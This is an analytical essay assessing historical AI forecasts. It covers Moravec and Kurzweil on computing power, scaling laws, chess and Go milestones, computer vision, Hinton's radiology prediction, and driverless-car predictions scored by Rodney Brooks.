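Moravec said that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s, a date that follows from the rate of growth. A good desktop computer in 1998 did about a billion instructions a second, so computers had to become 100,000 times faster, which takes 16.6 doublings. That would take 25 years if speed doubled every eighteen months, or 33 if it doubled every two years.

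Much of the estimate is guesswork, but even large errors change the predicted date relatively little. If the brain does a hundred times more computation than Moravec thought, the date is only 6.6 doublings, or ten years, later. Kurzweil instead multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. That is 200 times Moravec's figure, a difference of less than eight doublings.

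Moravec's hardware forecast held. In 2025 Nvidia began selling a graphics card for about $2,000 that does roughly 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second. These are simple parallel operations rather than the general instructions Moravec counted, but they are the kind neural networks use.

Moravec also thought the right programs would follow as computers got faster, because from 1960 to 1990 the typical AI program had only about a million instructions a second to work with. Computers became cheaper in those years, but researchers used the savings to get a machine each instead of sharing one large one. If he was right, the stalling that Dreyfus described reflected the limits of working with the computing power of an insect, and was little evidence about the methods. This is a good argument, and it fits the later history of neural networks, an old idea that started to work well on much faster machines.

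But Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a mind and left out the work of finding the right program. Training a network takes far more computation than running it. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, which would take a hundred years on a machine with the power Moravec estimated.

### Kurzweil's curves and his scores

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil says he began studying rates of technological change because companies so often build the right product at the wrong time. He extended exponential trends in computing and then judged how people would use the results. He justified this method with a "Law of Accelerating Returns", which holds that the pace of change itself speeds up, both in the evolution of life and in technology.

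Armstrong and colleagues tested such patterns by imagining small changes to history. A meteor could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years, and a worse Black Death could have held back European industry, so a law that fixes the timing of both is almost certainly wrong. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, does much better on this test, because it is hard to imagine an industrial civilisation in the past fifty years whose computers did not improve exponentially. They add that nobody agrees on why Moore's law works, which makes it harder to imagine the law failing. That is a poor reason for confidence, because a trend with unknown causes may stop without warning. Processor clock speeds did stop climbing quickly in about 2005, and later gains came mostly from doing more calculations at once.

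Other assessments of Kurzweil's 2009 forecasts gave success rates different from the volunteers' 42%. *Assessing Kurzweil* describes a second group, which worked without random assignment and found only 30% true or weakly true. Kurzweil has claimed 127 correct out of 147, in addition to the 102 out of 108 from the reviews he commissioned. The scores also depend on how graders divide his sentences into predictions. He wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. The graders treated these as separate predictions, and one grader, who marked the first false and the second true, wondered whether the second deserved any credit.

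Armstrong later repeated the exercise for the forecasts Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. This time 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements.

| Verdict | Forecasts for 2009 | Forecasts for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Could not decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 50% |

*Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores* lists the average score and the spread of opinion for each statement. The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all false predictions about virtual reality, such as that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images. They gave their best mark to the forecast that there would still be a human underclass, and their next best to the forecast that privacy would remain a political issue despite nearly unbreakable encryption. The privacy forecast took some foresight in 1999.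 Forecasts that most meetings and most teaching would be remote were false in 2019 but briefly true in 2020 because of the pandemic.

A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* found that Kurzweil, who extrapolates hardware trends, had done worse at predicting hardware than software. The carbon-nanotube chips he predicted showed no sign of arriving, while his forecasts about speech recognition and live translation had recently come true. Few people would have expected this from the methods of 1999.

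Kurzweil also greatly overestimated computing power. He expected that in 2019 a machine costing about $6,000 in 2019 dollars would do 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple computer that cost over $10,000 and did 1.1 × 10¹³, about 1,800 times fewer. A buyer who spent the money on graphics cards would have come closer but still fallen well short.

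Kurzweil and Moravec extended the same trend at different rates. To reach Kurzweil's figure from a billion calculations a second in 1999, computing speed had to double 24 times in twenty years, or once every ten months. Moravec's required a doubling about every eighteen months, close to the rate measured over the preceding decades. Armstrong and colleagues concluded from the 2009 scores that Kurzweil's model deserves more trust than his judgement. The later results support only the part of the model he shared with Moravec. Some of his admirers think he is right but early, and they can check this by scoring the same 105 statements again in 2029 and 2039.

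### Scaling

Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil could say how much better a program would get with more computing power. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured this for networks that predict the next piece of a text. They used the loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the piece that came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

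They found that the loss falls as a power law. For a network with *N* parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), enough data and enough training, it is roughly

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

Each tenfold increase in *N* multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, whatever the starting size.

| Parameters | Loss | Typical probability given to the right piece |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 9% |
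| 10 billion | 1.99 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 19% |

The last column is the geometric mean. The largest network in the fit had about 1.5 billion parameters, so the lower rows are extrapolations. Similar laws hold for the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computing power, with an exponent of 0.050. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude, and changes to the network's shape had little effect.

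With an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that small improvements are worth the extra computing power. A network first learns which letters and words are common, then grammar, and these account for most of the early gains. Further gains require knowing facts, following an argument or keeping track of what the people in a story believe. Branwen expected these abilities to emerge if researchers simply trained larger networks on more data, because having them is the easiest way to predict better.

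The evidence was GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, but it could do new tasks, including simple arithmetic, after seeing a few examples in its input. This revives the Dartmouth hope for general methods, except that the machine now finds the heuristics itself. The argument is also stronger than Simon's from 1957, because it includes a measured curve as well as a list of successes.

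The curve, however, shows average error, which a single ability may hardly affect. Suppose that one piece of text in 10,000 depends on a certain kind of reasoning, and that a network raises the probability it gives the right answer in those cases from 1% to 90%. It has gone from nearly useless to reliable at that reasoning, but its loss has fallen by only 0.00045, too little to notice on the curve. Slightly better spelling or more memorised names could cause the same fall.

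Abilities can also appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. If a task takes fifty steps and every step has to be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task about once in 200 attempts. At 99% a step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. To predict this jump from the loss, someone would also have to know how the loss relates to accuracy on each step. Further training, for example by rewarding correct answers, can change what a model does without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

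In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra computing power for larger networks, but Hoffmann's team found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the network. They showed this by training a network with 70 billion parameters that beat one with 280 billion, using about the same computing power. They also added a constant to the formula, because even a perfect predictor cannot know exactly what a writer will say next.

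With such adjustments, forecasts of the loss have been very accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted the model's final loss from networks trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems from runs with at most a thousandth. Other abilities were harder to predict. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been a good decision, given the odds and the fact that it had turned out badly. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

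## Chess and Go

Enthusiasts and skeptics disagreed about when a machine would beat the best human chess players, but many on both sides believed that winning would take the same abilities people use for everything else. If they were right, a machine champion would be strong evidence that human-level AI was near.

### Forty years instead of ten

In 1957, Simon forecast that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. This did not happen until 11 May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov (Hoekenga, *Mind over Machine*, 2007). Hans Berliner, a world champion of correspondence chess who later wrote chess programs, had laughed at the forecast. In a memoir on Chess Programming Wiki, he says he knew too much about chess to believe it. The program Simon was relying on had never played a tournament game, and nothing about it resembled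 master play.

In December 1965, with two years left, Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could yet play "even amateur chess". This was a fair description of the programs of the day. The program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost its last official game to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960, and its makers called it and two rival programs mediocre. Dreyfus separately predicted that digital computers would manage chess only to a small extent.

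In 1967 Dreyfus played Mac Hack, a program that Richard Greenblatt and Donald Eastlake had written at MIT, and lost. The game refuted neither his description of the state of the art nor his forecast, though people have often told the story as a refutation. Mac Hack did not exist when he wrote the description, and beating him was no great feat. He called himself a rank amateur, and *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack VI" (1967) annotated*, written by a chess coach, calls him simply a beginner. The forecast failed later, when programs began to beat grandmasters at the end of the 1980s.

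At a party in Edinburgh in August 1968, David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy in a friendly game. McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years, and Levy offered to bet £500 that this would not happen (Levy and Newborn, 1982, *The Levy Bet*). McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, each took half the bet. Papert, who had just written his attack on Dreyfus, later joined them in betting against Levy.

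According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy saw no point in a formal match before 1977, because no program was good enough. In 1978 he beat CHESS 4.7, the best program of the day, by 3½ to 1½ in Toronto. The game records on the Chess Programming Wiki show that he drew the first game and lost the fourth.

Levy's prediction was correct, and McCarthy's was wrong only about the date. Levy lost to Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, in 1989. According to the same wiki, he had not competed seriously for more than ten years by then. He might have held out a little longer at his 1968 strength.

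Experts were still divided in 1984, when a panel at a computing conference could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the top human chess player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. The goal began to seem within reach only in 1989, after two machines from Carnegie Mellon University had defeated grandmasters.

### A line through the ratings

Chess players have numerical ratings, so anyone could measure how fast the programs were improving. In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points below an opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) points a game, counting a draw as half a point. That comes to 0.24 for a player 200 points behind and 0.09 for one 400 points behind.

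In *Computer Chess*, an article in Dr. Dobb's, Stephen Coles extrapolated the ratings of the best programs and the best humans. He found that the programs had gained 800 points in twenty years, or 40 a year, while the humans had gained about 2 a year. His two trend lines crossed in 1997, at a rating of about 2,820. Coles must have written the article in about 1993, because he describes Deep Blue as due by the end of that year. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates it to 2002, which would make the projection hindsight.

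This was partly luck. Coles also wrote that the strongest program, Deep Thought II, had a rating of just over 2,550. His human line put the champion's level in 1993 at 2,820 − (4 × 2), or 2,812. The program was therefore 262 points behind and closing the gap by 38 points a year. Starting from its actual rating and keeping the same slope, it would have caught up in 6.9 years, in about 2000.

Coles thought the real date might be even earlier than 1997. IBM was planning a machine that could examine a billion positions a second, 200 times as many as Deep Thought II. Some speculated that it would be rated 3,400, and the team hoped to play Kasparov in 1994.

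That rating was far too high, as Coles could have worked out from his own figures. Searching one move deeper means examining roughly six times as many positions, so a machine 200 times as fast can search about three moves deeper. Coles reported that each extra move could add as much as 250 points, but only about 100 once a program had reached master level. Three extra moves would bring the machine to 3,300 at 250 points each, but only to 2,850, roughly Kasparov's level, at 100 points each.

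| Forecast | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer is world champion | 1967 | 1997, thirty years later than forecast |
| McCarthy, 1968: a program beats Levy | 1978 | 1989, eleven years later |
| Coles, about 1993, from IBM's plans | 1994 | 1997, three years later |
| Coles, about 1993, from the rating lines | 1997 | 1997 |
| The same slope, starting from 2,550 in 1993 | 2000 | 1997, three years earlier |

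The 1993 forecasts were easier to make because they looked only a few years ahead. Simon could not have extrapolated from past progress in 1957, because programs had no record yet. Moravec put the best program of that year at about 800 points, a beginner's rating, though he gave no source. For Simon's forecast to come true, programs had to go from there to 2,800 in ten years, a gain of 200 points a year, which is five times the rate Coles later measured.

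The date of the outcome is also debatable. Deep Blue won by a single point, a year after losing to Kasparov, and one short match can't show which player was stronger. AI Impacts notes that on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, programs did not pass the human record until 2006. The list covers programs on ordinary computers, so specialised machines probably passed it sooner. If ratings are the test, Coles's line may still have been several years too early. His forecast for human players was sound. ChessBase's *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* gives Bobby Fischer's peak rating as 2,785 in 1972 and Kasparov's as 2,851 in 1999, a rise of about 2.5 points a year.

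### Winning without general intelligence

The founders of AI believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior", according to a 1983 history of the field that Muehlhauser quotes. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter also linked chess to general intelligence, but he was less hopeful about chess programs. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that a program able to beat everyone would have to be generally intelligent and might sometimes not feel like playing.

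Deep Blue won by searching a tree of moves. *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) describes the method. The program lists its legal moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on to some depth. It then scores the positions at the ends of the branches with a formula that adds up the value of the pieces and of the squares they occupy. It works back from these scores, assuming that the opponent always picks the best reply, to find the move that guarantees it the highest score.

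Chess programs can search ahead despite the combinatorial explosion because most of the work is unnecessary. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that another move would let the opponent win a rook. It can reject the second move without checking the opponent's other replies, because one good reply is enough to rule it out.

This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the program's choice. In the ideal case, when the program looks at the best moves first, a search ten moves ahead with 30 choices a turn covers only about 2 × 30⁵ sequences instead of 30¹⁰. A computer that checks a million sequences a second would finish in 49 seconds instead of almost nineteen years. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. McCarthy later remarked that people also prune this way when they play, but that Turing, Shannon and other early chess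 programmers had not noticed it.

Search also got around a difficulty that Dreyfus had called "a matter of principle". He argued that to judge whether a piece is in danger, a program has to consider exchanges, checks and possible mates, which themselves depend on which pieces are in danger. He thought crude definitions would make the program play badly, and refined ones would make its reasoning circular. But a program with a crude definition of danger can play out the captures to see whether the piece survives.

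Dreyfus was more accurate when he predicted, in a rarely quoted passage, that a chess player who could leave calculating moves to a machine would be "a formidable opponent". In open tournaments in the mid-2000s, people using ordinary computers beat strong chess programs that played alone.

Deep Blue's play could look like human understanding. A Washington Examiner essay on the 1997 match reports that grandmasters said they would have taken the machine in the second game for one of the great human players if they hadn't known who was playing. Yet Deep Blue could only play chess, so Hofstadter's guess was wrong in substance. The founders' hope failed for the same reason, since a program could reach the top of chess without anyone learning much about thought.

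Hofstadter had changed his mind by February 1996, when Deep Blue took one game from Kasparov but lost the match. "I used to think chess required thought," he said in *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a *New York Times* story carried by The Spokesman-Review. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared playing chess without thought to flying without flapping one's wings. In 1979 he had treated chess as a creative art like music and literature, but now he thought that, of the three, only music and literature needed a soul. He was right to revise his view of chess, but he had no better reason than before to think that machines could not find another way to write music.

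In the same story, Simon says that Deep Blue does think, although he admits he hadn't foreseen how much brute force would contribute, while Searle compares the machine to a pocket calculator. They disagreed about the meaning of "think," which no game could have settled. Coles had made a more useful prediction in Dr. Dobb's. He correctly predicted that victory at chess would do little for robotics or expert systems because the method would not carry over, but he was wrong to suggest that brute force might lead to a Go machine.

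### A century, a decade or two years

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a Go enthusiast, told a *New York Times* writer that it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or longer, as the writer recalled almost twenty years later. Hut's reason was that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months, which was evidence of how weak the programs were at the time but not of how fast they would improve.

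There were better reasons to expect Go to take longer than chess. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of possible moves at about 40 a turn in chess and more than 250 in Go. Looking four moves ahead means considering about 2.6 million sequences in chess and more than 3.9 billion in Go. A greater problem was that nobody could write a good formula for scoring a Go position. A stone has little value by itself, and it may not be clear until much later in the game whether a group of stones will survive.

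From about 2006, programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which doesn't need such a formula. The program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, does this many thousands of times, and counts the wins. If it wins 73% of the random games that start with move A and 54% of those that start with move B, A is probably better. The program plays most of its random games from the moves that are doing well, so it explores those most deeply.

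Go programs improved quickly at first. John Tromp, a computer scientist and amateur player, had made a $1,000 bet much like Levy's, and in 2010 he beat the program Many Faces of Go by four games to none. In January 2012, he lost to another program, Zen, by three games to one, according to *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go*, a mailing list post. His loss came two years after his win, compared with eleven years for Levy.

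The same post allows a rough forecast. Zen climbed four amateur grades, called dan, in about three years, from 1-dan in 2009 to 5-dan by early 2012. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats a top professional as equal to a 9-dan amateur. At Zen's pace, the remaining four grades would have taken another three years, until 2015. The Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in 2011 and also arrived at about 2015.

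Repeating the exercise in 2014 would have given a very different date, 2028. By then the program Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional with a handicap of four extra stones on the board at the start. On the website's scale that handicap is worth 3½ grades, so Crazy Stone was at about 5½-dan. If programs had gained only half a grade in two years, they would need another fourteen years to gain the remaining 3½. This estimate is crude because the grades come from different kinds of games, but Schaeffer and colleagues also wrote that progress had slowed, and they expected programs to match the best humans "eventually".

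Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, guessed in 2014 that it might take ten years for a program to beat the top human players, though he added that he did not like to make predictions. Early in 2015 Michael Bowling, who had built a program that almost solved a form of poker, predicted it would take five years at most.

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one (Science News, *Year in review*, 2016). Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, prefers 2017 as the date of superhuman play. In May of that year AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, and in October DeepMind announced a version that had won 89 of 100 games against the one that beat Ke. Whichever date is used, Hut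 and Coulom were right that machines would win, but they predicted it would happen much later than it did.

### Why the trend broke

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks, as Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) explains. One network, trained first on games between human players and then by playing against itself, picked out the few moves worth considering. The other estimated who would win from a given position. Together they dealt with both difficulties that made Go harder than chess. Schaeffer and colleagues had hoped to win with random games and "a dash of knowledge", without evaluating positions. AlphaGo did evaluate them, but a network learned how from examples, so nobody had to write the formula.

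AlphaGo's design is close to Dreyfus's account of chess players, who notice what matters on the board before they work through any moves. Its first network does something like this noticing, and its search works through the moves. Dreyfus described skilled play well, but he was wrong to think that a digital computer could only work through moves.

A trend in ratings combines the effects of better methods, faster computers and more effort. In chess these changed gradually, and faster search kept improving play for decades. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump between 1984 and 2018 larger than ten years of earlier progress. Progress in Go was less regular. According to computer-go.info, extra computing power did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, but it became useful again with Monte Carlo search. Late in 2014 programmers began to try the kind of neural network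 that had recently transformed image recognition, and a trend line fitted to earlier ratings could not include the effect of this new method.

DeepMind also put far more effort into Go than anyone before it. Most earlier programs were the work of one or two people, and at one event in November 2014 the programs ran on laptops. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, and against Fan Hui it used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. In DeepMind's tests, more hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating by several hundred points. Some of the apparent leap therefore came from greater spending, which a forecaster might have anticipated.

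The leap also looks more sudden than it was because some data are missing. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) plots the best ratings on a server where Go programs play each other. The ratings rise slowly until 2012 and are much higher in 2016, but the server was down in between.

As in chess, winning did not require general intelligence, since AlphaGo could play only Go. But AlphaGo's method was more general than Deep Blue's. Before the match with Lee, one researcher quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) called AlphaGo the first clear hybrid of deep learning and search, and a more significant advance in machine learning than Deep Blue.

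In 2014 Schaeffer and colleagues called programs that could play only one game "idiot savants", and wrote that nobody had found a good way for a program to learn an arbitrary game from its rules. At the end of 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone by playing against itself. It trained a separate network for each game. Berliner had written that, after the success of brute force, he doubted anyone would ever try to build a chess program that learned to play in a human style. AlphaZero beat the strongest conventional chess program of its day while examining about a thousandth as many positions a second.

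## Seeing, driving and handling objects

When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, Aja Huang, a member of DeepMind's team, read its moves off a screen and placed the stones on the board. Picking up a stone is so easy for people that few early forecasters thought it would be hard for a machine. Simon was a partial exception, admitting that machines to replace eyes, hands and legs were much further off.

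### A summer's work on vision

In July 1966 Seymour Papert asked MIT's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) describes a program that would divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos". It would then describe the shape and surface of each region, and name the objects by matching them with a list of known ones. Papert wanted it to handle non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background by the end of July. In August the group would move on to cigarette packs and batteries against more complicated backgrounds, and then to tools and cups.

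The computer scientist Matthew Turk calls the often repeated story that MIT asked an undergraduate to solve computer vision that summer an urban myth. In *50 years of computer vision* (2016), a mailing-list post, he recalls what Minsky told a class he was in. Minsky said that an undergraduate, Gerald Sussman, did run the project, but that the goal was only to build one early vision system.

Papert's memo supports Turk, but the August goals were still far too optimistic. The MIT group's *1968–1969 Progress Report* described the problem of building a visual system for the real world as "incompletely understood". *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) says that in the early 1970s the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed. Programs could not reliably name everyday objects in ordinary photographs until the 2010s, so the plan's goal was met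 more than forty years late.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec was one of the first to see that vision was so hard because computers were much too weak. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that working on stereo vision in the early 1970s convinced him of this. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought the existing machines were fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

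In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This is now called Moravec's paradox. In the 1991 essay, he roughly estimated that average computers were a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving in the real world. Carnegie Mellon's chess computers could beat grandmasters, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

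His explanation was evolutionary. Over hundreds of millions of years, animals that saw and moved badly died, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at seeing and moving. People don't notice the skill because everybody has it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are bad at it in absolute terms, but they had nothing to compare themselves with before computers.

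Moravec's paradox implies that machines will master reasoning first and perception last. Early history fits this order. Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining objects in photographs until the 2010s.

Computer vision then improved quickly. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in a yearly contest called ImageNet, in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories. With five guesses per photograph, their network missed the right label about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up. By 2015 the best network missed less than 4%, while a researcher who had practised for the test missed about 5%. These scores somewhat overstated the networks' ability. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs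 in the same way in 2019, the networks' first-guess accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on them. This drop fits Mitchell's argument, but the networks that had done best on the old photographs generally did best on the new ones too.

In 2015 machines could label photographs about as well as people, but no machine could write a sensible essay or follow a long argument. This is the reverse of the order that Moravec's paradox implies. Moravec himself made a more careful forecast than the paradox, since he thought perception would come once computers were fast enough. He was right that speed mattered, because the networks that labeled photographs needed fast graphics processors. But he was wrong about the method. In 1991 he listed neural nets among the fads that produced "simple showcase demonstrations" and then bogged down on real problems.

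The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the rule and that it mostly reflects which problems researchers find interesting. Thousands of tasks, such as judging how bright an image is, are easy for both people and machines, and nobody writes papers about them. Others, such as predicting stock prices, are hard for both, and serious researchers avoid them. When both groups are left out, the remaining tasks make it look as if what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. He also doubts the evolutionary explanation, because reasoning outside closed worlds like chess needs common sense, which is supposed to be hard for machines.

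This is a good objection to using the paradox as a general law. But the objection does not explain why a task stays hard after researchers take a strong interest in it, and they have been interested in robots for sixty years.

### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He thought it was obvious that deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. He was making a claim about jobs as well as one about reading images.

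The claim about images was at least too early. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) reports that by September 2026, AI systems could help find abnormalities, measure tumours and prioritise urgent scans, and some could draft an interpretation or suggest a diagnosis. Wu still expects radiologists to catch the systems' mistakes, and worries that trainees who rely on AI will not learn to do this.

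The best results come from narrower tasks. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, against 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' readings by 44%. But the trial compared radiologists with and without AI, so it can't show whether the software would do better alone. Hinton's claim also covered everything radiologists read, not just mammograms. Interpreted that broadly, his five-year prediction was wrong, and his ten-year prediction now looks too early as well.

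The claim about jobs was essentially wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025 and that demand was growing fast. Siddiqui, in *Addressing Radiology's Workforce Crisis* (November 2026), described a continuing shortage and rising scan numbers. An opinion piece, Dans (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists*, puts the growth in demand at 26% in ten years and adds that nearly all radiologists use AI daily. The 600 missing workers that people cite from Jones (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, are not evidence about radiologists' jobs, because they are San Francisco Bay Area imaging technicians, who operate the scanners.

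Hospitals may need more radiologists even if AI helps each one read scans faster. If each radiologist reads 30% more scans with AI but the number of scans grows by 50%, hospitals need about 15% more radiologists (1.5/1.3 ≈ 1.15).

Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong*, writes that Hinton has admitted the error about jobs. Hinton's admission to the *New York Times* in 2025 was narrower. He said that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair account of the half of his forecast about image analysis. But his advice to stop training radiologists was about jobs, and following it would have done harm. An American doctor who started specialist training in 2016 finished in about 2021, so there would have been almost no new radiologists since then.

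### Driverless cars

Driverless cars had an early success that seemed to signal fast progress. In 1995 a car from Moravec's university crossed the United States from Washington to San Diego. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec reports that it drove itself more than 95% of the time. The trip was about 2,800 miles, so a human could still have driven up to about 140 of them. Even when the car drove itself, it only steered, and the researchers worked the pedals.

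Skeptics made mistakes too. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that was hard to automate, because they could not imagine anyone finding the set of rules that drivers follow. Six years later, Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads, with people on board to take over. The economists were badly wrong about what cars would do, but their argument about hand-written rules has held up fairly well, since the cars depend heavily on learning from examples.

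Company executives were then too optimistic. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, collected twenty of their predictions from around 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he reports that none of the eighteen due by the end of 2025 had come true, even late.

| Forecast | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2016: cars without steering wheels in a commercial ride service | 2021 | Ford gave up its driverless-car venture in 2022 |
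| Elon Musk, 2016: a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
| Musk, 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Service began in 2025 with about 30 cars and a human monitor in each |
| Brooks, 2018: driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within an area of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco, 2024, with some limits |
| Brooks, 2018: driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Five cities at the end of 2025 |

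Two companies now carry passengers in the United States with nobody in the front seats. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, served Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta at the end of 2025. It planned to add Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in 2026. Brooks expected Waymo to do so in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in July 2026, though the company had cut back on freeway driving in May after several safety incidents. Amazon's Zoox covers small areas of Las Vegas and San Francisco. By 2025, Baidu was running driverless taxis in Wuhan and other Chinese cities, and WeRide was running them in Abu Dhabi.

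Whether these cars are "fully driverless" depends on the definition. A Waymo that gets stuck can contact a person in a control centre, who might tell it to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right. The companies do not publish how often this happens. Brooks says people believe it is every few miles, but that is hearsay. He refuses to call such cars driverless because, he says, everyone in 2018, including the companies, used the word to mean cars that needed no human help. He has a point about the companies' promises, but the forecasts about taxis were mainly about removing the driver, and Waymo has done that in the places it serves.

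### Rodney Brooks's scorecards

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published forecasts about cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He labeled most of them "no earlier than" a certain year, some "by" a certain year, and a few "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

His tables contain 53 forecasts, counting each date separately. By July 2026 he had scored 34, including seven before their dates had arrived, and the other 19 were still open. It was reasonable to score some early. For example, Waymo would have to expand from ten cities to fifty in a single year for driverless taxis to be in 50 cities before 2028.

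His own summary in January was that the forecasts had held up "pretty well" and that he had been a little too optimistic overall. The details are less flattering:

- Twenty-four of the 34 said "no earlier than", and only one of these has clearly failed. It is the San Francisco taxi service, which came eight years before his date.
- Nine said that something would happen by a given year, and three of these failed. He expected two American companies to have launched people into orbit by 2022, space tourists to be making short flights more than once a week by 2026, and a conversational program that keeps long-term context to be in use by 2025.
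- The remaining one was that no regular Hyperloop service (passenger pods in low-pressure tubes) would run between two cities in his lifetime. He scored it as right when the last company trying to build one closed.

A "no earlier than" forecast is correct even if the event never happens. Brooks wrote that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so he was right, although he now thinks he was far too optimistic. Academics and journalists nearly always start discussing a technology's limits, and three of his six successful "by" forecasts required only that they do so for deep learning.

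Brooks also scores his own predictions. He predicted that no major city would have a driverless taxi service before 2021, even one with fixed stops and limited hours. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, and a stricter judge might have counted that against him. He was, if anything, too hard on himself about the conversational program, since chatbots that remembered earlier conversations were in wide use by 2025.

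Even with these reservations, his forecasts about driverless cars were much more accurate than the executives'. He has scored ten of his own and found nine correct, while all eighteen of theirs were wrong.

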